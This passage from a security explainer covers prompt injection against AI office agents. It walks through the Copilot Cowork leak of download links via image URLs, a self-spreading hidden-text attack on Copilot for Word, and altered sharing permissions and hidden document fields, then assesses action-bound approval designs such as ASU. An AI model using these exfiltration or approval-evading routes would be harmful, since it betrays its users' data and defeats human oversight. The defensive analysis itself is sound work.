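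Users can make it harder for an invitation to reach their calendar. Nassi and colleagues describe three Google Calendar settings, which add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The last option should hide an unanswered invitation from an agent that reads only the calendar, though an agent that also reads email could still find it. Limiting invitations to known senders would block many strangers but do little against a colleague, the most likely attacker in a case like Miggo's.

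## Sharing permissions on files and links

A calendar event can include a link to a file, but the file's permissions determine who can open it. An agent that can edit those permissions can expose a file without sending anyone a message. Suppose Sam asks the agent to give Dana read access to a Google Drive spreadsheet of third-quarter sales figures. The approval screen shows only "Share Q3 sales figures with Dana Reyes."

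### What a permission record contains

After Sam approves, Drive records Dana's access as a permission. Google's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines a permission as a grant of access to one person, a group, a domain or everyone. A permission can cover a single file, or a folder and everything inside it. One file can have several permissions, such as one that lets Dana read it and another that lets a group comment. Microsoft's *Permission resource type* describes a similar record in Microsoft Graph, which covers files in OneDrive and SharePoint as well as Outlook mail.

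| Part of the permission | Google Drive | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | A person, a group, everyone in a domain, or anyone | A person or group, an invited email address, or whoever a sharing link covers |
| Role | Includes reader, commenter and writer | Read, write or owner |
| End date | Optional | Optional |
| Inheritance | Whether the access comes from a folder, and which one | Can name the folder, but OneDrive for Business and SharePoint leave this out |
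| Notice | The sharing request has a setting for a notification email | Inviting someone by address sends an email |

As with calendar notices, Google's notification setting belongs to the request, so the file's sharing list wouldn't show Sam whether Drive had emailed anyone.

Software that checks the list also has to request the right fields. By default, Google guarantees only a few, including the type and role, so a program might learn that some user can read the file but not which one. Google can also return a display name, the full name on the person's Google account. A stranger can name an account "Dana Reyes", so a check has to compare email addresses, not display names.

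Microsoft requires a separate permission for inbox rules, but it says a program can create a sharing link with only Files.ReadWrite, the general permission to read and change the user's files. An organisation that lets an agent edit Sam's documents may therefore also be letting it create links to them.

### One request in four altered versions

Slightly simplified, the correct call for Sam's request to Google Drive looks like this:

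```
fileId:                 (identifier of the spreadsheet)
type:                   user
role:                   reader
emailAddress:           dana.reyes@example.com
sendNotificationEmail:  true
```

A hijacked agent could alter it in at least four ways.

| Altered version | Change in the call | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person | emailAddress is dana.reyes@example.net | A stranger can read the spreadsheet, and Dana can't |
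| Editor instead of reader | role is writer | Dana can change the figures |
| Anyone with the link | type is anyone, with no address | Whoever gets the link can read the spreadsheet, even without a Google account |
| Folder instead of file | fileId identifies the folder that holds the spreadsheet | Dana can read every file in the folder, including files Sam adds later |

If the agent shares the file with a stranger instead of Dana, she may complain that she can't open it. To avoid this, the agent would have to share the file with both of them, which takes two calls because each call creates one permission. A single email, by contrast, can go to both addresses. If every call needs approval, Sam gets a second chance to refuse. A group address is harder for him to judge because the call doesn't list the group's members.

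Dana was supposed to read the figures anyway, so the wrong role doesn't show her anything new. The role matters more if an attacker controls her account, or if the agent has changed the address too. An editor may also be able to give other people access. thenote.app's *Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions* mentions a Drive setting called "Editors can change permissions and share", which owners can turn off.

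If the agent opens the file to anyone with the link, Dana can still read it, so the sentence on Sam's screen remains true. The attacker still needs the link, unless the agent also uses Google's separate setting to make the file discoverable through search. Link access can last a long time. An older version of Google's Drive interface allowed end dates only on permissions for people and groups. Microsoft's links work indefinitely unless they are given an end date or the organisation has a default expiry policy. They also normally open the current version of the file, so a stranger who gets a link in October can read the figures Sam adds in December.

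In Microsoft's interface, a sharing link's scope can be anonymous, meaning anyone with the link can use it, or limited to the organisation or to chosen people. The scope argument is optional, and if the agent leaves it out, Microsoft creates the organisation's default type of link. Sam could therefore read every argument in the call and still not know whether outsiders could open the file. An administrator can disable anonymous links so that the agent can't create one that works for anyone.

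The folder version is probably the hardest to notice in the arguments, because Dana's address and role are correct and only one opaque identifier has changed. Google explains that a folder's permissions pass down to everything inside it, including subfolders. If the folder contains 60 files, Sam's approval gives Dana access to all 60. An attacker would benefit by controlling Dana's account, or by combining this change with a wrong address or an open link.

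Users may not be able to correct the mistake on the spreadsheet alone. According to Google's *共用檔案、資料夾和雲端硬碟*, the Chinese edition of its developer guide to sharing, users can't remove inherited access from a single file in a shared drive and have to change the folder instead. In a personal My Drive, according to the guide, they can set a lower role on an individual file. But thenote.app reports that Google stopped letting users restrict individual items in a shared folder from 22 September 2025, so the guide may be out of date on this point.

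### Moving a file or sending a link

An agent can also change who has access to a file by moving it, because the file inherits access from its new folder. *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), by the security company PromptArmor, points out that Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, reorganises folders and could move sensitive files to places that more people can read. It lists this as a risk and doesn't describe an actual attack. An approval screen for the move might show Sam the file and its destination, but not who can open files there.

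If a file is moved to a company-wide folder, other employees' AI tools could find it too. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that can be a great deal (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). The file could appear in answers to colleagues who would never have looked for it.

Sending a link can also lead to a permission change. According to Google, when someone inserts a Drive file into an email, Gmail checks whether the recipients can open it. If they can't, Gmail prompts the sender to change the file's sharing settings before sending. The sender can give access to only the recipients or to anyone with the link. With the second option, people who receive a forwarded copy get the same access.

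According to Google's *Restrict the access users can give to files*, such prompts also appear when someone links to an unshared file in Google Chat, mentions a person without access in a comment, or attaches a file to a calendar event whose guests can't open it.

Sam might therefore widen a file's permissions while thinking mainly about an email. If the agent had drafted an email with a link to the wrong file and a stranger among the recipients, Gmail would prompt Sam to share that file with the stranger. The prompt would also give him a reason to look again, particularly if he thought every recipient already had access. Google describes these prompts for people using its own applications. An agent that sends mail through a connector might not trigger them, and would then need a separate sharing call to make the link work for a new recipient.

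Administrators can limit the choices in these prompts to the recipients, or to the recipients and the organisation. Under the strictest setting, Sam couldn't use the prompt to give access to anyone with the link, but he could still share the file with a stranger who was on the email. People who already had access would keep it.

### Download links that don't appear in the sharing list

Microsoft lists ordinary sharing links, but not pre-authenticated download links, among a file's permissions, where an owner can find and remove them. When a program asks to download a file, Microsoft sends the program to a pre-authenticated link, a temporary web address that already contains the necessary authorisation. Anyone who has the address can download the file without signing in.

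The program has only requested read access to the file, so it needs no new permission. Sam could compare the sharing list before and after and see the same names. A rule requiring approval for every permission change wouldn't apply either.

The main protection is that the link expires quickly. Microsoft's *Download user files* tells developers to use the link immediately. But an attacker who downloads the file before the link expires can keep the copy indefinitely.

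### The Copilot Cowork disclosure

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) discussed under the same title on 26 May, describes how a hijacked agent could leak these download links. Cowork was then in preview and could read almost anything in Microsoft 365 that its user could. It has since become generally available for work and school accounts, according to Microsoft. PromptArmor's demonstration went as follows:

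1. The user added a skill, a file of instructions for a particular kind of task, without knowing that it contained planted instructions.
2. The user asked Cowork to review the week's work, and Cowork loaded the skill.
3. The hijacked agent obtained pre-authenticated download links for the user's files.
4. The agent sent the user a Teams message containing external images, with the download links inside the images' web addresses. Cowork did not ask for approval.
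5. The user opened the message, and Teams requested the images from the attacker's website. The attacker could read the download links in those requests and fetch the files.

The attack worked in all five trials, but with so few trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The same planted text worked both when Cowork chose automatically between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and when the researchers selected Opus 4.7. The more capable model leaked more documents because it searched for the user's recent work more thoroughly.

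The links reach the attacker only when the user opens the message, and they may have expired by then. PromptArmor doesn't report how long the links lasted. The user also had to add an untrusted skill, although PromptArmor says planted text from a web page or a connector could start the same attack.

Cowork also lets users schedule tasks, which they are likely to do for a weekly review. If the review uses the malicious skill, it could leak a new set of files every week.

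### Why a rule about recipients missed the leak

Microsoft told users that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions, "like sending an email or posting a message in Teams". PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages addressed to the user without asking first. Users had no setting to change this.

The recipient field was correct, but the message body contained the attacker's web address, and opening the message made the user's own software contact the attacker's server. The exception for notes to oneself probably seemed safe because such notes normally share nothing with anyone else. A rule that required approval only for recipients outside the company would also have missed the leak, because the only recipient was the user.

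A better rule would also check the body for addresses that load automatically. Teams and Outlook could block external images in messages written by an agent, which would close this route even if the agent remained hijacked. Cowork could treat getting a download link as a sensitive action, since anyone with the link can download the file using the user's access.

It's unclear whether an approval prompt would have prevented the leak. Microsoft's documentation describes a preview for Teams messages and a "Show parameters" option for the technical details. If the preview displayed the images but not their addresses, the user might have seen an ordinary summary of the week. The addresses would probably have been in the parameters, but the user would have had to open the parameters and recognise the leak. Cowork's record of the completed task didn't show the message's contents, even when the researchers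 expanded it.

### Microsoft's response and the available protections

PromptArmor's account includes no reply from Microsoft, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has changed the exception for messages to oneself. PromptArmor presented the problem as a risk of the product's design, not as a specific bug. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* doesn't mention the exception and says that Cowork prompts the user before sending an email. This isn't evidence of a fix, because the documentation that PromptArmor quoted said almost the same thing while the exception existed.

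Microsoft did fix another Cowork flaw that year. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how malicious code in a skill could communicate with an attacker's server despite the restrictions on Cowork's isolated environment. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated it. The report doesn't cover messages that Cowork sends to its own user.

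Administrators can stop Cowork from obtaining download links by blocking downloads from a SharePoint site or for files with a particular sensitivity label. Cowork can still use the files' contents in its answers. The block also restricts employees, who can then view the files only in a browser and can't print them, download them or open them in the Word and Excel applications. An organisation could reasonably block downloads of payroll records, but probably not of every document.

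PromptArmor also recommends that organisations forbid the "Don't ask again" option when Cowork sends messages or modifies files. This wouldn't have prevented the May attack, because no prompt appeared, but it could help with altered permissions. According to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*, sharing a document typically requires approval, but a user can skip further prompts for similar actions in the same conversation, as in ChatGPT's developer mode.

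### Whether attackers have changed permissions directly

The Cowork attack did not depend on changing a permission. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes another attack that did not depend on a permission change. In that attack, Cowork saved private data to the user's own OneDrive, which the attacker could already read.

The more recent *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, each starting with an email that the target didn't have to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that data could leave through an image address, a saved file link or code, but doesn't specify whether the file link involved a new sharing permission. Microsoft patched all three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world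 attacks.

It is unclear from these cases whether anyone has made a hijacked agent change a sharing permission directly. But they show that an attacker who wants a copy of a file may not need to change its permissions, because the agent can already read it. A changed permission would be more useful to an attacker who wanted to keep reading a file as Sam updated it, or to see whatever he later added to a folder.

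## Hidden data in attached documents

An attacker doesn't need permission to open a user's files if the user emails the data out in an attachment. For a call like Sam's, even the trusted card that Kodathala and colleagues built would show only the attachment's name, and a preview of the attachment usually shows only its pages.

### What a file carries besides its pages

A current Word, PowerPoint or Excel file is a ZIP archive of smaller files called parts, according to MITRE's *Template Injection* (2018). Some parts hold the visible text, while others hold comments, settings or document properties such as the author and title. A program can also add custom properties with any name and text.

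A PDF contains objects that a viewer doesn't display. Photos carry their own metadata, which can include where they were taken.

The table describes typical behaviour. Some programs have settings that change it.

| Hidden data | Where the file stores it | Does an ordinary preview show it? | Does it survive conversion to PDF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and title (Word, PowerPoint, Excel) | In a part for standard properties | No | Often |
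| Custom properties (Word, PowerPoint, Excel) | In a separate part | No | Depends on the converter |
| Comments (Word) | In a comments part | Depends on the viewer | Only if the converter includes comments |
| Tracked changes (Word) | In the main text, marked as inserted or deleted | Depends on the viewer | Only if the converter includes the markup |
| Speaker notes (PowerPoint) | In a separate part for each slide | No, if it shows only slides | Only if the user exports the notes |
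| Hidden sheets (Excel) | With the other sheets, plus a setting that hides them | No | Usually not |
| Address of a remote template (Word) | In the document's settings | No | No |
| Author and title (PDF) | In an information dictionary or a metadata stream | No | Already a PDF |
| Annotations (PDF) | In objects separate from the page text | Not always | Already a PDF |
| Location data (images) | Inside the image file | No | Sometimes, if the PDF keeps the original image data |

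Converting a file to PDF does not reliably remove its hidden data. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao and Lauradoux, 2021) shows the metadata of a PDF made with Microsoft Word 2010, which still includes the title and an author's name. The paper also warns that a person can clean a PDF's own metadata but forget the metadata of the images in it.

A hijacked agent could use hidden fields to send private data out of a company or to pass instructions to the next agent that reads the file.

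### A clean report with a stolen price in it

Suppose Sam asks the agent to write a delivery report for Lee, a buyer at another company, and to email it as a Word file. Lee is negotiating a new contract with Sam and has sent him an email with planted instructions. The hijacked agent writes an accurate report, but it also opens Sam's pricing spreadsheet and copies one line into a custom property of the report. Slightly simplified, the file contains:

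```
Page 1:            412 of 420 orders arrived on time between July and September.
Author:            Sam Okafor
Custom property:   Reference = "Lowest price we can accept: 41.50 per unit"
```

The approval screen shows Lee's correct address, no blind copy and a polite cover note. If Sam opens the attachment, he sees one page with nothing wrong on it. Lee opens the file's properties and reads the price on the Custom tab.

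Every argument in the email call is correct, because the agent put the stolen text into the attached file in an earlier step. Sam could have caught it then if that step had needed approval and the approval screen had shown everything the agent wrote. But a product could easily treat saving a draft as harmless, since nothing leaves the company at that point.

This method works only if the attacker gets the file. A stranger could not read data hidden in the properties of Dana's report unless the agent also blind-copied them or the company later published the report. It suits an attacker who already exchanges documents with the victim, such as a customer, a supplier or the other side in a lawsuit.

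### How often hidden data gets past review

People leak hidden data by accident. In February 2003, the British government published a Word file about Iraq's security organisations, and a researcher used its revision log to identify the authors and their government positions. In 2005, the Multi-National Force in Iraq published a PDF report on a shooting after covering up the classified passages, but readers could recover them by copying and pasting the text.

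Adhatarao and Lauradoux measured the problem on a larger scale in 2021 by extracting the hidden data from 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries.

| What the PDFs revealed | Number of files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name in the visible text | 1,783 | 4% |
| Author's name in the metadata | 13,166 | 33% |
| Software that produced the PDF | 30,155 | 76% |
| Author's operating system | 16,805 | 42% |
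| Folder path of an inserted image or file | 1,814 | 5% |

Some of this hidden data could help an attacker choose a target. For example, one employee of a Pakistani agency produced PDFs with Word 2007 from 2014 to 2019, and old software often has known vulnerabilities.

The researchers classed 9,509 of the files (24%) as sanitised, meaning someone had removed the metadata. They could still recover some information from 6,196 of those (65%), though often only the name of the software. The US National Security Agency publishes guidance on cleaning PDFs, but none of the 82 files from its own website reached the researchers' highest level of cleaning.

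Authors who want to stay anonymous also sometimes leave identifying data in their files. Adhatarao and Lauradoux cite a 2006 study of 43 papers submitted anonymously to a conference. Three of the papers revealed who wrote them, one through a metadata field and two through images.

These studies show that hidden data often survives until publication, but they don't measure how often a careful reviewer would miss it. Many agencies may never have checked for it, or may not have minded if readers learned which software they used. The studies also concern data that ordinary software added automatically. A hijacked agent could choose the field that a reviewer is least likely to open, so the risk from a deliberate leak may be higher than these rates suggest.

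### What removal tools miss

Word, PowerPoint and Excel include a tool called Document Inspector, which searches a file for hidden data and offers to remove it. Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents presentations or workbooks* lists what the tool can and can't do.

| Program | What it removes, among other things | What it misses or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
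| Word | Comments, tracked changes, standard and custom properties, text formatted as hidden | White text on a white background, objects behind other objects |
| PowerPoint | Comments, properties, text in speaker notes, most objects outside the slide area | Pictures in speaker notes, objects outside the slide area that have animations, objects behind other objects |
| Excel | Comments, properties, hidden rows, columns and sheets | Pictures and charts in hidden columns, objects behind other objects, and links to other workbooks, embedded files, macros and cached data, which it finds but can't remove |

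Document Inspector would have removed the stolen price from Lee's report, but Sam would have had to run it after the agent's last edit, and he had no particular reason to suspect the file. Location data in photos isn't on Microsoft's lists of what the tool removes. The list for Word includes the name of a document's template but doesn't specify whether the tool removes the address of a remote template.

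Removing all hidden data isn't always an option. If Sam sends a contract back with tracked changes, the other side needs to read the changes, and a company may rely on custom properties to file its documents. Microsoft recommends running Document Inspector on a copy, because users can't always restore what it removes.

For PDFs, Adhatarao and Lauradoux found Adobe Acrobat's tool the most thorough of those they tried. ExifTool, a free program that online forums often recommend, did much worse because it deletes the reference to the metadata but leaves the metadata in the file. They used an ordinary text search to recover the metadata from all 1,237 PDFs that agencies had cleaned with ExifTool. Converting a PDF to the older PostScript format and back removed a lot, but they couldn't easily tell what was left. Newer versions of these tools may behave differently.

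### Instructions for the next agent

An agent usually works from the text that software extracts from a file, which can differ from what a person sees on the page. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless test in which Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, were given a PDF of an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. One version contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway.

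There are several ways to make an agent read something different from what a person sees. Earlier document attacks hid instructions in places such as metadata and low-visibility text, according to *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026). *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a test set for hidden instructions in PDFs, explains that an attacker can also alter a font so that the characters on the page differ from the ones software extracts. A person could then read one account number while the agent reads another.

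In these cases, an attacker prepares the file and the agent only reads it. Måløy (2026), in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, showed that an agent can also write hidden instructions into a new file. The attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, worked like this:

1. The attacker shared a Word document with instructions in white eight-point text.
2. The user drafted a report with Copilot and used that document as source material. Copilot for Word ignores colour and font size when it reads a document, so the model received the instructions as ordinary text.
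3. Copilot halved financial figures in the report. It also copied the instructions into the report and hid them there.
4. When someone used the report as a source for another document, Copilot did the same again, even if the original file no longer existed.

Each new copy of the instructions requires another drafting or editing step in which Copilot reads an infected file, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*. But the user may not have to choose that file, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's OneDrive for relevant material, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

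Måløy reported the attack on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it that month. A new editing feature in April blocked the attack's original wording, but Måløy got a reworded version through within a week. On 14 July Microsoft upgraded the model to GPT-5.5, and the next day Måløy reproduced the attack with the newer GPT-5.6. No robust fix for this kind of attack existed when Måløy published on 28 July.

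Måløy recommends reviewing documents before attaching them as sources and again after Copilot edits them. A careful reader could notice that the figures are half what they should be, but would have to look for the hidden instructions separately. Document Inspector can't detect white text on a white background, which is how Måløy hid the instructions in the first document. Sam could reveal such text by selecting the whole document and changing the font colour.

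Other tools look for hidden text directly. *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool that detects hidden instructions to language models in documents. CrackedPDFs describes it as looking for differences between what the model receives and what a person sees. But PhantomLint is designed to find instructions, so it might not flag a stolen price in a custom property.

### Files that contact a server when someone opens them

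A remote template is a file at an outside address that Word can fetch for a document's layout when someone opens the document. It isn't a place to hide much text, but if the address belongs to an attacker, the template can contain malicious code. The document contains no malicious code until Word fetches the template, so a scanner that examines only the document may find nothing.

Attackers have used remote templates for years. MITRE lists the Russian groups APT28 and Gamaredon among those that have used them to deliver malicious code. Dragonfly used a similar reference to make the victim's computer try to log in to an outside server, a technique for stealing credentials. Gamaredon can also add remote templates to documents already on a computer it has broken into, so colleagues may receive the malicious reference in a familiar file from someone they know.

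A hijacked agent that can edit Word files could insert a remote template into a report that Sam is about to send. None of the cases MITRE lists involved an AI agent, and no publicly disclosed attack seems to have used one this way.

### What hijacked agents have written so far

Måløy's attack is the clearest demonstration of a hijacked agent adding hidden data to a document. It put instructions in the body of the document, not in a property or comment, and it altered figures rather than leaking private data. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed prompt injection for years, said its hidden text was the first he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

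No publicly disclosed attack, either in the real world or demonstrated on a finished product, seems to have made an agent hide stolen data in a document property, comment, tracked change, speaker note, hidden sheet or image's metadata. Lee's report is an example of a plausible but unreported attack.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) simulated attacks that plant a false memory about the user, which an agent then acts on in a later conversation. Of the attacker's 200 goals, 45 were about stealing data, combining nine methods with five settings such as healthcare and corporate finance. Five of these goals involve hiding data in a document's or image's metadata, and another five involve putting it in secondary fields such as notes and comments. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model.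 That range covers many other kinds of action, so it doesn't show how often an agent would hide data in a file's metadata.

On the web, people already put instructions for AI agents in places that visitors don't see. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 674 such instructions in comments in web pages' code and 221 in the pages' metadata tags. A site's owner can add these instructions without hijacking anything, so the counts are not evidence that agents wrote them. An agent that reads a document's comments or properties could encounter hidden instructions there too.

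## Building an approval screen from the real action

A blind-copy recipient, a reply address and a sharing role are easier to check than data hidden inside a Word file, because each is a value in the tool call. Software that the agent can't alter can read those values, show them to the approver and then run exactly that call.

### Seeing what you sign

Electronic signatures raised the same problem long before AI agents did. A person reads a contract on a screen, but the signature covers a file, and malicious software could display one document while the person signs another. Weng traces the remedy to the principle "what you see is what you sign", which requires the display to match the signed content. Some banking devices and hardware wallets, which store the keys to cryptocurrency, send the transaction details straight from a protected chip to a trusted display, so an infected computer can't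 change what the user reads.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) applies a similar idea to payments. When a customer approves an online payment, the payment provider must tell the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code, and the provider may accept each code only once. A code for a batch of payments must be specific to the total and to the listed payees, so nobody can add a payee to an approved batch. The European Commission justified these requirements by the higher risk of fraud in remote payments.

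An equivalent rule for email would tie Sam's approval to the complete list of recipients, but an approval for an email has to cover every argument. An amount and a payee describe a payment fairly well, whereas Sam's email has six arguments, and a stranger's address could do harm in "to", "bcc" or "replyTo".

### ASU, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues published ASU (Agent Step-Up) in October 2026 as a reference design for their tests of attacks on approval. Its main part is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that holds the credentials for services such as email. The agent can ask the gateway to send an email but can't send one itself. Sam's call would go through seven steps:

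1. The gateway compares the call with a closed list of arguments for that tool, each with a type such as "recipient" or "text". It refuses a call with an argument that isn't on the list, so a hijacked agent can't add an address under an invented name.
2. The gateway normalises the values. For example, it puts email addresses in lower case, converts international domain names to a standard encoding and makes file paths absolute.
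3. It gathers every recipient, account, web address and file path into one list of targets, whichever argument they came from.
4. It applies a policy, which can allow the call, refuse it or require approval. A first-time recipient can trigger approval, as can a large payment, a deletion or a burst of actions.
5. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and builds a card from it. The title lists every target, and the gateway checks each one for a first-time recipient.
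6. Sam opens the card on his phone, which gets it directly from the gateway. If he approves, a passkey (a cryptographic key held on the phone) signs a digest of the call.
7. The agent asks the gateway to go ahead, and the gateway runs the stored call once.

Normalising the addresses stops two spellings of one address from counting as two recipients. It also exposes look-alike letters. If an attacker registers a version of example.com with a Cyrillic letter, the standard encoding turns the domain into a string that begins with "xn--". *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), an earlier design, similarly converts equivalent actions to the same form before deciding whether to authorise them.

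Other rules for the card cover text the agent wrote. The gateway replaces a long run of blank characters with a marker showing how many there were, so padding can't push an address off the screen. It adds "arg." before every argument name, so an argument named "Verified recipient" doesn't look like one of the gateway's own labels. It puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

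The gateway itself adds only a few milliseconds, but Sam's approvals take longer. With simulated approvers, ASU completed all 97 ordinary tasks from AgentDojo and required an average of 0.75 approvals per task.

### How a blind copy changes the card and the digest

Suppose the agent prepares Sam's email correctly. Leaving out the attachment and a few technical lines, the card would look roughly like this:

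```
SEND to "dana.reyes@example.com"

arg.body:     "Hi Dana, here is the Q3 report. Sam"   [text]
arg.subject:  "Q3 sales report"                       [text]
arg.to:       "dana.reyes@example.com"                [recipient]

Digest: A
```

With a blind copy, the same email produces a different card:

```
SEND to "dana.reyes@example.com", "records@example.net"
Warning: 2 recipients
Warning: first-time recipient "records@example.net"

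arg.bcc:      "records@example.net"                   [recipient]
arg.body:     "Hi Dana, here is the Q3 report. Sam"   [text]
arg.subject:  "Q3 sales report"                       [text]
arg.to:       "dana.reyes@example.com"                [recipient]

Digest: B
```

A and B stand for digests, which are long strings of letters and digits. The gateway computes a digest by writing the call in a standard form and applying SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length string. Adding the bcc line changes the text, so the digest changes too. The design assumes that nobody can find two different calls with the same digest.

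If someone adds the blind copy after Sam has approved the first card, the gateway finds that B doesn't match A and runs nothing. If the hijacked agent included the blind copy from the start, the digest check won't catch it, because Sam's phone would sign B, the correct digest for the email with the blind copy. Sam can then catch it only by noticing the second address on the card.

How the gateway treats a reply address would depend on whether and how the developer declares replyTo in the list of arguments. If the developer declares it as a recipient, the false address appears in the title and goes through the first-time check. If the developer declares it as text, the address appears only among the arguments. If the list omits replyTo, the gateway refuses the call.

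Someone could also change an attached file after Sam's approval without changing ASU's digest, because the digest covers the values of the arguments, and for an attachment that value would normally be a file path. Teaching slides from UT Austin show a stricter check, in which the approval also records a digest of the file and the program verifies it again just before acting. The program also checks that the recipients still resolve to the same people, which would help if somebody had joined a group address since the approval.

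### What the phone signs

Slightly simplified, ASU computes two values:

```
h = SHA-256(the call in standard form)
c = SHA-256(version label, h, approval number, one-time code, standing permission)
```

The phone signs c. Because c includes the approval number and a one-time code, Sam's signature for one email can't authorise another, or the same email a second time. Anyone with his public key can check later that his phone signed that digest, which the unsigned flags in most agent runtimes can't prove. The IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification, proposes a similar signed receipt that people other than the agent's operator could check.

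The last item in c matters only if Sam ticks "allow similar" on the card. The gateway then creates a standing permission for that tool and session, with an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed. Payment amounts can vary up to a cap, and free text can vary up to a set length. A permission to send reports to Dana therefore wouldn't cover an email with a blind copy to a stranger. In ChatGPT's developer mode, by contrast, a remembered approval covers later calls to the same tool even if their arguments differ.

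AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that with standing permissions, people exercise judgement when they grant the permission rather than at each action. It advises developers to limit each permission to a specific command, pattern of parameters or resource. Even ASU's narrow version leaves some room for abuse, because a hijacked agent could put private information in the body of a permitted email to Dana.

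Showing the approval screen on a separate phone made no measurable difference in the team's experiments. A card on the agent's own computer, also built by trusted code, performed the same in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three differed because only the phone system, ASU, offered standing permissions. But the experiments never gave the attacker control of the computer's display. An organisation that worries about that, or needs a signed record of approvals, has more reason to use a phone.

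### What the proofs assume

The researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that looks for attacks on security protocols and can prove that a model allows none. The agent in the model chooses every call, sees everything the gateway returns and can send any message it likes. The team checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and each one held or failed as expected. The central result is that no action runs unless the person approved that exact action beforehand. It depends on three assumptions:

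- The person decides from the trusted fields of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the person's own device can register the first passkey for the account.
- The web page that displays the card is honest.

When the researchers removed any one of the three assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first, for instance, the agent can describe a payment of 5 to Alice while the call pays 500 to an attacker. The person reads the description and approves, and the phone signs the digest of the larger payment. The guarantee that an approval runs at most once does not depend on any of these assumptions.

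The third assumption is needed because the phone's passkey system signs the challenge without showing what it stands for. The agent can't reach the page, but someone who broke into the gateway could show Sam a card that omits the blind copy and have him sign the digest of the email that includes it. A hardware wallet with its own display avoids this weakness.

The proofs also cover only the model of the gateway. The team used ordinary tests to check the roughly 5,600 lines of code that implement it. The model leaves out the free text that can vary under a standing permission.

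### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

Microsoft (2026) describes its Agent Governance Toolkit as an open-source layer that enforces policies on agents while they run. In June 2026 the project accepted an approval design that Kodathala and colleagues say binds approvals to actions in essentially the same way as ASU. The software computes a digest of the whole action, accepts each approval only once and blocks the action if any check fails. A language model's output can't count as human approval.

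The design did well when the team tested the project's code. Changing the action after approval caused a mismatch, and adding a recipient field changed the digest. One flaw is that the toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own format. For three of five sample numbers, a checking program written in another language would compute a different digest and reject a valid approval. This is inconvenient but safer than accepting a false one.

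Microsoft's design leaves the contents of the approval card to the application's developer. The design would stop anyone from adding a blind-copy recipient after Sam approved the email, but he would see one added earlier only if the developer chose to display it. The application also has to limit the number of requests, since the toolkit allowed 50 pending approvals in the test.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

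*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), divides a purchase among several parties. The merchant signs the checkout details, and the shopping agent passes them to a "trusted surface", which shows them to the user and obtains a signature. The trusted surface must run on predictable code and may not delegate any work to a language model. Before completing the sale, the merchant verifies that the approved digest matches the checkout it created.

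These checks withstood every attack on binding that Kodathala and colleagues ran. The weak point was the sample card mentioned earlier, which shows the payee's name instead of the identifier. Its code also doesn't limit the name's length or handle invisible characters.

The protocol also has a mode for users who aren't present. The user approves limits in advance, and the agent later signs a purchase that fits them. Nobody looks at the final payee before the payment, so the user's protection depends on how tight the limits are. If a limit is a total budget, the developer has to record earlier purchases, because otherwise two payments that each fit the budget can together exceed it. PayPal notes that trust in the protocol also depends, for now, on curated lists of approved participants.

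### Consent Integrity

Weng's design, Consent Integrity, is for programming agents that run commands on a computer. It sets four conditions:

1. Software outside the agent builds the display from the actual action.
2. The display includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go.
3. The agent can't draw over the display or answer in the person's place.
4. Only the approved action can run.

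The second condition is hard to meet for commands, because an attacker can encode a command so that the reader can't understand even an exact copy. Weng's prototype decodes what it can and marks the rest as "uninspectable", so the reader at least gets a warning. It also has a list of trusted programs whose harmless-looking commands can run without a prompt.

Two tests show the drawbacks of that list of trusted programs. On 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary programs, the prototype let 10% pass silently, all of them through trusted programs. On 28,798 examples of normal commands, it marked 87% as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce interruptions but let more abuse through.

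Emails are easier to show on an approval screen, since the arguments have names and most values are readable. But a call that shares a Google Drive folder identifies the folder only by an opaque ID, so the screen would have to look up the folder's name and contents to be useful.

The prototype builds the display text and checks digests, and it blocked all three attempts to swap an action after approval. It assumes that the agent can't bypass it or tamper with the screen.

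| Design | Who builds the card | Does the approver sign? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | The gateway | Yes | Relies on an honest web page |
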